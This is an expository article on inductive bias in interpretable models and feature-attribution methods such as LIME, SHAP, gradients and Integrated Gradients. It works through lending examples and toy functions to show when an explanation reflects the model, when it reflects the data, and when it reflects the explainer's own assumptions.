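# Inductive biases in interpretable models and explanation methods, and when explanations can be trusted

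## Inductive bias in models and in explanation methods

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions by which a method prefers one function over others that fit the same observations. The term comes from machine learning, where a program learns from recorded cases, such as past loans and whether they were repaid, to predict the outcome of new ones. The function it learns is the model. Some models are simple enough for a person to read. For the many that are not, researchers have built explanation methods that describe a finished model from the outside, often by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Such a method also generalizes from a limited number of observations, so it has an inductive bias too.

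Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan and may want to know the reasoning, either to prepare a stronger application or to contest a false premise. Both uses require an explanation that describes the lender's model. An explanation that mostly reflects the explanation method's own assumptions would lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

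### Why data alone cannot settle a prediction

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate the idea with toy blocks. A learner has to work out which blocks are stable on a table from two examples, a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that prefers rules about size and color may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that uses only shape concludes that cubes are. Both rules fit the examples, but they give opposite predictions for a small blue sphere.

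Gordon and Desjardins distinguish representational bias, which determines the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it tries them. A learner that tries color before shape can correct itself after a blue sphere rolls off the table, but a learner whose language has no term for shape cannot, however many blocks it gets. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) point out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a concept may be impossible to describe, and therefore to learn, if the language is wrong.

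More careful reasoning from the data cannot remove the need for a preference, as a counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock face, and an unknown function that maps each of them to a number in the same range. Suppose we observe that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and want to predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers, with about 15 quintillion for each. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged predicts 0, while a certain cubic polynomial fits the observations just as well and predicts 9.

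Nearly everyone would answer 0. The usual defense, that a good fit is less likely to be luck when it comes from a family as small as the straight lines, applies equally to the rival function, because there are 361 straight lines here and Ebtekar and colleagues construct a family of 361 cubics that contains the rival. A preference for low-degree polynomials isn't safe in general either. It does very badly on a simple rule that gives 0 for every input below 10 and 10 for the rest. Past success can't justify the preference, because if each earlier problem counts as one observation, the same counting applies to the next problem. The preference has to come from outside the data. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a very general preference for short programs that may draw on all the information already available, but nobody can compute that ideal exactly, and practical methods rely on narrower assumptions.

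Inductive bias is sometimes confused with social bias and statistical bias. Social bias is unfair treatment of a group of people. Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* defines statistical bias as the error that remains after averaging the predictions of models trained on many samples of the same size. Inductive bias can cause this error. For example, a method that can fit only straight lines has an inductive bias toward lines. If the truth is a sine wave, the method also has statistical bias, because the average line misses every bump. If the truth is a straight line, the method has the same inductive bias but no statistical bias.

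### Readable models, explainers and six assumptions

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose designers have restricted its form so that people can read it directly. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability. The credit-scoring company FICO uses it, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that FICO gave interpretability as a reason. An additive model, also known as a generalized additive model or GAM, replaces each feature's weight with a curve, so risk can climb with age up to 40 and then level off. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, usually on one feature at a time, and gives every case in the same leaf the same prediction. A rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules, and the first rule that matches a case determines the prediction.

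A model's form alone does not make it readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a linear model with few weights can be hard to understand if its inputs are the unintelligible output of another system, as Sokol and Vogt (2023) note in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. Additive models stay more readable as they grow, because a reader can take one curve at a time. People can misread even a small, clear model. Sokol and Vogt cite 2022 work by Bell and colleagues in which people looking at a drawing of a tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which it need not be.

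An explainer is applied to a trained model. Some explainers produce a surrogate, a simpler function fitted to the model's outputs. Others produce attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in a single prediction. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) connects the two by proving that eight popular explainers all amount to fitting a linear function to the model, each over its own neighbourhood, the set of inputs over which the description should hold.

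Six assumptions recur in both interpretable models and explanation methods. Locality means that a description has to hold only for inputs close to a given case. Linearity means that equal steps in a feature always change the output by equal amounts. Additivity is a weaker assumption that allows nonlinear effects but no interactions, so a feature's effect does not depend on the values of the other features. Sparsity means that only a few features matter. Smoothness means that inputs close together get similar outputs. Monotonicity means that the output only rises, or only falls, as one feature rises and the others stay fixed.

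### The data, the model and the explanation

Explaining a prediction involves the pattern in the data, the function the model learned, and the class of functions the explainer can express, and each can differ from the others. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) accordingly distinguish errors between the data and the model from errors between the model and its interpretation.

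A hypothetical lender shows how the errors can occur separately. Its applicants fall into four equal groups, defined by high or low income and high or low debt. In the records, 25 percent of applicants with low income and high debt defaulted, compared with 5 percent of everybody else. High debt therefore raises the default rate only when income is low, which is an interaction. The lender trains two models on these records. A decision tree can split on both features and reproduces the rates exactly. An additive model can only add one amount for high debt and another for low income, and the last column shows its least-squares fit.

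| Applicants | Default rate in the records | Decision tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Low income, low debt | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| High income, high debt | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| High income, low debt | 5% | 5% | 0% |

An explainer that can express only sums of single-feature effects, again fitted by least squares over the four groups, attributes 10 percentage points of risk to high debt and 10 to low income for both models. This is exactly right for the additive model. In the tree, high debt adds 20 points if the applicant's income is low and nothing if it is high, so the explainer's figure of 10 is an average that is wrong for every applicant. A high earner who pays off a debt because of this explanation would not lower the risk the tree predicts.

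Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. The explanation is faithful to the additive model but not to the tree. Data fidelity is agreement between what a model shows and the true pattern in the data, which the tree has and the additive model lacks. An applicant who gets the additive model's explanation learns precisely how the lender reached its score, but also learns something false about who defaults. Stability is whether the explanation stays the same when someone retrains the model or reruns the explainer. Rerunning the explainer on the tree gives 10 points every time, so the explanation is stable even though it is wrong.

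Whether an explanation reflects the model or the data can depend on a setting in the explanation method. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub and compared two versions of the Shapley value, an attribution method from game theory. One version follows the correlations between features and can give credit to a feature the model never uses, while the other breaks those correlations. For each applicant, they ranked the features both ways, then reset the top features to their averages one after another, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the ranking that broke the correlations, which makes sense, since changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot change its output. In a second test, on a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes,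 the version that followed the correlations found more of the right genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two versions should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

They also suggest that spreading credit over correlated features could help detect discrimination by exposing a model's indirect use of a sensitive feature that its designers left out. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that an explanation can hide discrimination when a protected attribute shares its credit with its proxies. Both can be right, because sharing gives credit to an attribute that the model lacks but reduces the credit of one that it uses.

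Test accuracy is poor evidence of data fidelity. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models with different algorithms on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Three of the models had similar accuracy, but one showed no racial difference in risk while the other two did. The models also disagreed about whether risk grows with length of stay. Each model's curves can be read directly, so they are faithful to the model, but the models cannot all match the pattern in the data. One possible cause is a preference for few features, an inductive bias that can hide a social bias by moving the effect of race onto a correlated feature such as zip code, where readers are unlikely to look for it.

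Later work found that the stability of an interpretation is not associated with the accuracy of the predictions either. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, refitted common methods on many random splits of tabular datasets and compared the resulting feature rankings. The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. No method was the most stable across the datasets. The underlying problem was already known in 1995, when Dietterich and Kong grew decision trees on 200 different samples from a problem whose true boundary was a diagonal line. The average tree made 821 errors on the test points, and 644 of them came from variation between trees.

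Gan and colleagues treat stability as a precondition for reliability. This seems right for conclusions about the world, which should hold up in a new sample, but the case is weaker for explanations of a particular model. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to explanations of similar cases and lists several reasons why these may differ. The explainer is at fault if the difference comes from its random sampling. But the model's output may also change steeply between two similar applicants. A faithful explanation then has to change too, and smoothing out the difference to gain stability would make the explanation less accurate.

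### When an assumption reveals the model

In the lender's case, assuming additivity revealed the additive model's structure but replaced an interaction in the tree with additive structure. The central question about any explainer is when its assumption reveals the model's structure and when it replaces that structure with the assumed one.

Han and colleagues propose model recovery as a minimum standard, meaning that an explainer should return the model itself whenever the model belongs to the explainer's own class of functions. Given this standard, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* seems somewhat too sweeping in treating a mismatch as a structural consequence of working only from a model's inputs and outputs. The mismatch exists for the tree but not for the additive model. However, the applicant receives the same two numbers in both cases and cannot tell which case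 applies.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove theorems about this difficulty in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They represent what the recipient already knows as a set of functions the model might be. The prediction for one applicant rules out some of these functions. An explanation is informative if it further narrows the possible predictions for other applicants. A faithful explanation may fail to do this, because one that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but adds no information.

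If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the model's slope and prediction at one point determine the whole function. If the model can also have wiggles too small to matter for any prediction, the slope at a single point can be almost anything, and it carries no information about the model's output for any finite sample of other applicants. Günther and colleagues similarly find that SHAP, an explainer that computes Shapley values, is informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about trees of unrestricted depth. The negative result holds even for additive models built from trees of unrestricted depth, although the version of SHAP they study returns each feature's own contribution to these models, measured from its average.

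So a match between the explainer's assumption and the model's form is not enough if the recipient cannot also count on the model being simple. The negative theorems are strict because they concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations without this guarantee can still be useful for debugging or exploring data. Someone who wants to contest a loan refusal needs more, so the lender could add a fact about the model to the explanation, such as a limit on the depth of its trees.

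## Explanation as approximation by a simpler function

Explainers come from several unrelated traditions. Some take derivatives of the model, some delete features and measure how much the output changes, and one uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. But the eight explainers that Han and colleagues studied all fit a linear function to the model. They differ in where they fit the function and how they measure the error, and these choices can change the explanation a great deal.

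For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ and take the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The model is a pure interaction, so no linear function can match it, and every explainer has to replace it with a different function. Several explainers also need a baseline, an input that represents absent features. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0, but the choice is rarely this obvious with real data.

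### The explainers and their formulas

The simplest explainer is the gradient, which lists the model's slope in each feature:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies it to image classifiers and justifies it as a linear approximation. Near a given image, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the classifier's score with a weighted sum of the pixels, whose weights are given by the gradient. In the example, the slope in x₁ is x₂ and the slope in x₂ is x₁, so the gradient is (3, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03.

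SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + ξₖ)/∂xᵢ, where each ξₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed this because the slopes of an image network can change sharply over tiny distances. As they moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person, the slopes for a single pixel changed significantly. An average over nearby inputs seemed more meaningful than the slope at one point. Günther and colleagues later showed that a single gradient carries information about other predictions if there is a limit on both the size of the slopes and how fast they change. A limit on size alone is not sufficient. The slopes of x₁·x₂ change slowly and evenly, so the noise averages out and SmoothGrad returns (3, 2) again.

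Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, xᵢ·∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, which gives (6, 6). In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Here the two products add up to 12, twice the output. Setting either feature to zero while holding the other fixed lowers the output by 6, so each feature gets credit for the full output.

Occlusion deletes one feature at a time and records the drop in the output:

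occlusionᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

It also gives (6, 6), for the same reason. The two methods agree because x₁·x₂ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. They differ when the function is curved. For the one-feature model f(x) = x² at x = 3, occlusion gives 9 and gradient times input gives 18.

A slope can also miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the feature is responsible for the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

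IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function, the slope is 1 on half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, which means its attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. In the running example, the path consists of the points (2α, 3α). Along it, the slope in x₁ grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope in x₂ averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3.

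LIME works with switches. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Each part has a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if the part stays and 0 if it goes. LIME generates many versions of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on each version, and fits a linear function of the switches to the outputs:

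minimize Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − b − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)² + a penalty for complexity

Here x_z is the version that the switches z describe, and the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x_z and the original grows. The penalty usually limits the number of parts with nonzero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula has no intercept b, but *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) includes one in its account of LIME for tabular data. The choice of parts limits what LIME can express. For example, a model may label photographs as retro because they have a sepia tone, which no list of patches can describe.

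The example has four versions of the input. Three contain a zero and give 0, and the fourth gives 6. Switching x₁ on raises the output by 0 when x₂ is off and by 6 when it is on. If all four versions count equally and there is no penalty, the least-squares fit averages these two effects and gives x₁ a coefficient of 3. The same holds for x₂, so LIME also gives (3, 3), with an intercept of −1.5.

Shapley values start from a similar idea. Suppose the features come on one at a time, beginning from the baseline, and each gets the change in output at the moment it comes on. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. With d features, and with v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are on, this is

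φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In the example, turning on the first feature changes nothing, and turning on the second adds 6. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 3, the average of 0 and 6. SHAP usually replaces the fixed baseline with an average over the data.

The formula needs the output for every subset of features, and there are 2ᵈ of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a regression gives the same numbers. Their method, KernelSHAP, has the same form as LIME but drops the penalty and gives a version that keeps k of the d features the weight

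π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, which forces the surrogate to be exactly right at the baseline and at the input. This is completeness again, under the name of local accuracy. In the example, the two attributions must therefore sum to 6. The only remaining errors are at the versions with one feature on, where the model gives 0 and the surrogate gives φ₁ or φ₂. The sum φ₁² + φ₂² is smallest when both are 3. In practice KernelSHAP uses a random sample of the subsets, and *FastSHAP* (2021) notes that it often needs many of them for an accurate estimate.

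### One definition for eight methods

Han and colleagues define an explanation as the solution of a fitting problem. Someone chooses a class G of simple functions, a neighbourhood Z and a loss ℓ, which measures the disagreement between the model f and a candidate g. The explanation is

g* = the g in G that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over random disturbances ξ from Z

A perturbation may be additive or multiplicative. The loss must also be valid, meaning that its average is zero exactly when the model f and the surrogate g agree on every perturbed input. This rules out some common practices, such as ignoring the signs of the gradients, because a surrogate with only positive weights can't reproduce a model with a negative weight. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures in 2017 by ignoring the signs, since the gradient for a dark ball on a bright background has the opposite sign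 to that for a bright ball on a dark one.

All eight methods use linear functions for G. Their loss is either the squared difference between outputs or the squared difference between slopes, which Han and colleagues call gradient matching. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise instead of flipping switches.

| Method | Disturbance of the input | Loss | Result for x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
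| Gradient | Add Gaussian noise, with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Squared error | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random fraction between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | (3, 3) |
| Gradient times input | Multiply the whole input by a fraction approaching 1 | Gradient matching | (6, 6) |
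| LIME | Switch off random features, favoring versions close to the input | Squared error | (3, 3) if unweighted |
| KernelSHAP | Switch off random features, with Shapley weights | Squared error | (3, 3) |
| Occlusion | Switch off one feature at a time | Squared error on the drop in output | (6, 6) |

A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so gradient matching finds the single set of slopes with the smallest average squared distance from the model's slopes over the neighbourhood. That set is the mean of the model's slopes. If noise is added to the input, this mean is SmoothGrad, and it approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. If the input is instead multiplied by a fraction α, the chain rule introduces a factor of xᵢ, and the mean is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. For C-LIME, the least-squares weights equal the average of f(x + ξ)·ξ divided by σ².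 By Stein's lemma, this equals the average gradient, so C-LIME converges to SmoothGrad even though it never computes a gradient.

The methods do not all fit the definition exactly. Occlusion fits it only loosely, because it approximates the drop in the output rather than the output itself. Han and colleagues also write their linear functions without an intercept, which does no harm when the noise averages to zero but matters for switches. Without an intercept, the unweighted LIME fit in the example gives (2, 2), because the surrogate has to pass through 0 at the baseline and balances its errors across the other three points.

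Some well-known explainers fall outside the definition. DeepLIFT, for example, passes credit backwards through the layers of a neural network by its own rules. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that such rules can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, whereas a method that approximates the function would give both the same attributions. Lundberg and Lee do count DeepLIFT among the methods with a linear explanation model, but they mean that its attributions add up like the terms of a linear function, which does not require them to minimize any error. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still uses the definition with the same conditions.

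The table also shows why agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right. Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and unweighted LIME all give (3, 3), but for different reasons, and a small change to the problem can make them disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller on the straight path from (0, 0). Shapley values give each feature one half because the output stays at 0 until both features change from 0 to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

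LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the versions of the input. If each missing feature halves a version's weight, the coefficients for x₁·x₂ rise from 3 to 4. As the weights concentrate on the original input, the coefficients approach 6, the value that occlusion gives. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's usual weights with the Shapley weights significantly changes how nonlinear effects are divided among features.

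### The no free lunch theorem

If the answer depends on the neighbourhood, one might hope for an explanation that does well on all of them. Han and colleagues prove that this is impossible when the model is not in the explainer's class. They measure the gap between the two by

d(f, G) = the minimum over g in G of the maximum over all inputs x of the loss between f and g at x

This is the error that even the best function in the class makes at its worst input. Suppose that the inputs of x₁·x₂ range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3, and that the loss is the absolute error. The best linear function is then 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. It is off by 1.5 at each corner of the rectangle, and no other linear function has a smaller maximum error, so d(f, G) = 1.5. (This is also the surrogate that the unweighted LIME fit found, since 1.5 per unit over two units makes 3.)

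According to the theorem, if an explanation g* has a loss of at most some small number ε throughout one neighbourhood, then there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G).

The proof uses the input at which g* has its largest loss. This loss is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the class achieves. We can take the straight line from the original input to this one as the second neighbourhood, so g* has a loss of at least d(f, G) somewhere in that neighbourhood.

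For example, the gradient's surrogate is the plane tangent to the model at (2, 3), which is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6. The plane is almost perfect near that point, but at (0, 0) it returns −6 where the model returns 0, an error four times the theorem's minimum.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. Specifying one is good advice, but the theorem supports it less than its name suggests. An adversary chooses the second neighbourhood and may choose inputs that nobody cares about. If x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers, d(f, G) is infinite for x₁·x₂, because every linear function has arbitrarily large errors on some distant inputs. Those errors don't matter to a lender with no applicants in that region. The theorem also concerns the largest loss in the neighbourhood, whereas an explanation is defined as minimizing the average loss, so a single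 input with a large loss is enough for a neighbourhood to count against g*.

The proof also involves no trade-off between neighbourhoods. It never uses the assumption that g* does well in the first neighbourhood, and it applies equally to the best linear function overall. The theorem establishes that if f is not in G, any function from G must differ from f somewhere, with a loss of at least d(f, G). It doesn't show that success in one place causes failure in another, or that one explanation cannot beat a second in every neighbourhood of practical interest. When f is in G, d(f, G) is 0 and the theorem guarantees only a loss of at least zero, which is true of any explanation.

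### Weights, or weights times inputs

The model recovery standard applies only when f is in G, the case the theorem does not cover. A method meets the standard if it returns f for at least one neighbourhood of its own type, so it may need noise of a particular width.

On continuous inputs, only three of the eight methods pass. Take the linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10). The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, (4, 1). Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return the weights times the inputs, (4, 10), which reverses the order of the two features. This happens because the surrogates of these five methods take the fraction or the switch as input instead of the feature itself. Turning the second switch from 0 to 1 moves x₂ from 0 to 10, so its coefficient has to be 10. If the surrogates took the feature values, they would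 recover the weights, and Integrated Gradients would become a plain average of the slopes along the path, without the multiplication by the input.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend the three additive-noise methods for continuous data, or modified versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. But it is debatable whether (4, 10) is a failure. Anyone who knows the input can divide by it to recover the weights, unless a feature is zero. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats the two kinds of numbers as answers to different questions, which should be compared separately. A weight measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of the change in output. An applicant needs the weight to find out how much an extra thousand dollars of income would help, and the product to find out how much of the score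 comes from income. Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent features, wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), also measures a contribution, relative to the average applicant.

Multiplication does have a drawback, because a feature whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if 0 stands for black, a map that multiplies each pixel's slope by its value will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognizes the ball correctly. They also warn that a sharp edge in such a map may come from the photograph rather than the classifier.

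Recovery fails more seriously when the perturbations miss how the model behaves between the sampled points. Han and colleagues use sine waves for both the model and the surrogate. In their simplest case, the model is f(x) = sin(πx) and the input is x = 1. Keeping the feature or setting it to 0 gives only two inputs, 1 and 0, and the model returns 0 for both. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore all give the feature an attribution of 0, although the output rises to 1 halfway between the two points. A sine-wave surrogate does not help, because sin(πx), sin(2πx) and the constant 0 all fit the two observations perfectly. The gradient at x = 1 is −π, which does show that the output depends on the feature. Integrated Gradients uses gradients from the points in between but still returns 0, because completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the outputs at the two endpoints.

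The recommendation depends on the type of data. If the model accepts only zeros and ones, continuous noise would produce values it cannot accept, while the switching methods recover a linear model exactly. For features with several discrete values, such as number of children, none of the eight methods guarantees recovery in general. Han and colleagues suggest designing a new method for this case by choosing a suitable disturbance, and they describe how to build other variants similarly. For example, adding a penalty on the number of nonzero slopes to SmoothGrad's loss would produce a sparse SmoothGrad.

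### How the test decided the winner

In 2022, Han and colleagues checked their theory on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), contains 20 features of countries between 2000 and 2015 for predicting life expectancy. The other, from FICO, describes applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC). For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained the predictions for 100 randomly selected test cases.

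They first compared seven explainers from a standard software library with their own fitted versions. On a network for the WHO data, each explainer was very close to its fitted version. The explainers formed two clusters, with the gradient and SmoothGrad in one and the five multiplicative methods in the other. In a second experiment, they used a linear regression as the model so that recovery was possible. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned its weights, and the other five returned the weights times the inputs, as the theory predicts.

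The third experiment compared how well explainers rank the features of a case by importance. Han and colleagues perturbed the features that each explainer ranked lowest, which should hardly change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The results were consistent across datasets and models, and also when they perturbed the top-ranked features.

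Han and colleagues present this as an illustration of the no free lunch theorem, but much of it may have a simpler cause. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the size of wᵢxᵢ, while adding noise changes it in proportion to the size of wᵢ. The first test therefore favors methods that return weights times inputs, and the second favors methods that return weights, even when the model is linear. Their tests did include linear regression, where d(f, G) is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. The networks may also have been only mildly nonlinear, since on the HELOC data all three reached 75 percent accuracy and the logistic regression reached 74 percent.

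Under either reading, evaluating explainers by deleting features favors the explainers that work by deleting features. Günther and colleagues also cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which different explainers still gave widely different results.

### What "local" means

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, reject part of this account. They argue that Shapley values depend on the coordinates of the input but not on its surroundings, are unrelated to the gradient, and "do not perform any kind of local function ...". They cite Han and colleagues for the view they oppose.

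*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Shapley values and tabular LIME don't reflect how close an input is to a jump in the model's output. The model returns 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, and the data follow a standard normal distribution. With x₂ fixed at 2, the Shapley value of x₁ is 3.75 for every positive x₁, whether 0.01 or 10, and −3.75 for all others, even though a small change in x₁ can flip the output between 8 and −4 only near 0. Tabular LIME also gave x₁ a constant attribution on each side of 0. LIME weights each perturbed input by how many of the original features are kept, not by how close the replacement values are to the original ones.

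Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that fitting a line to nearby points did not solve the problem. When x₁ was slightly below 0, the line gave x₂ a positive attribution even though x₂ lowers the output there. They propose keeping the Shapley formula but drawing the replacement values from inputs similar to the one being explained, so that the attribution of x₁ shrinks as x₁ moves away from 0.

Researchers define "local" and related terms differently. For Bordt and von Luxburg, a local approximation describes the model at inputs with similar feature values. For Lundberg and Lee, distance depends only on which features are replaced, so an input with one feature replaced is close to the original however much that feature's value changes. Han and colleagues use "neighbourhood" more broadly, for any distribution of perturbations applied to the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based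 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reserves "local" for methods that describe the effect of infinitesimal changes. It applies "global" to methods that measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline, even when they explain a single prediction.

Separating the terms resolves most of the conflict. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values solve a regression problem, so they do give an approximation. The surrogate is linear in the switches, not in the features, so Shapley values can reproduce any additive model, including one with jumps. But Bordt and von Luxburg are right that the approximation is not local in the ordinary sense. Even in terms of switches, the KernelSHAP weights are no higher near the original input than near the baseline. With ten features, a version that keeps only one has the same weight as a version that keeps nine, and the baseline has the same infinite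 weight as the input itself.

Günther and colleagues point out that a gradient depends only on an arbitrarily small region around the input, while SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at all points that share at least one coordinate with the input, most of which may be far away. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that averaging over all subsets of features further weakens the connection to the individual case, and that positive and negative effects can cancel, so that a feature that influences the decision gets a SHAP value of zero.

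A rejected applicant could get a faithful Shapley value for income and still misuse it to judge whether a small raise would get them the loan. The value compares the applicant with the baseline population. It would be the same for someone just short of the income threshold and someone far below it if the model treats them alike, even though only the first could get the loan with a small raise.

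## Locality: how large a neighbourhood an explanation describes

A small raise and a large one can affect a loan application very differently, so an explanation has to make clear how large a change it covers. Take the one-feature model f(x) = x + 0.5·sin(20x), a straight line with ripples. Its slope at x = 0 is 1 + 10·cos(0) = 11. But the least-squares line fitted to the model between −1 and 1 has a slope of only about 0.97, because the ripples nearly cancel out over that interval, and other intervals give other slopes.

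| Interval around 0 | Slope of the best-fitting line |
|---|---|
| Infinitesimally small | 11 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 7.5 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 1.9 |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.16 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.97 |

Each slope is right for its own interval. If x rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.109, which the slope of 11 predicts almost exactly and the slope of 0.97 underestimates by a factor of ten. If x rises by 1, the output rises by 1.46, and the slope of 11 gives far too large an estimate. An explanation that gives a slope without an interval is therefore ambiguous. The slopes for intermediate intervals can't be inferred from the two extremes, because as the interval widens the slope falls to 0.16 before it climbs back towards 1.

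Shapley values are local in a third sense, because they explain one case by comparing it with others that may be far away. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average output over the data. If the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the output at x = 0 and the average output are both 0, so the feature gets an attribution of 0. "Local" can therefore mean infinitesimally close to a point, within a stated distance of it, or about one case compared with others. For this model, the corresponding results are 11, 0.97 and 0.

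*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) removes the ambiguity by defining a local explanation as a region around the case together with a simple function that approximates the model there. Under this definition, "a slope of 0.97" is incomplete without a region, such as "between −1 and 1". The paper leaves out Shapley values because it is unclear which region they would describe.

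### How LIME builds its neighbourhood

LIME always ends with a weighted regression of the model's outputs on the switches, but the software creates the artificial cases differently for tables, text and images.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default procedure for tables. LIME cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. To create an artificial case, it picks one bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. The switch for a feature is 1 if the drawn value is in the same bin as the original value, and 0 otherwise. A coefficient therefore applies to a condition such as "income is between 30,000 and 45,000", not to income itself.

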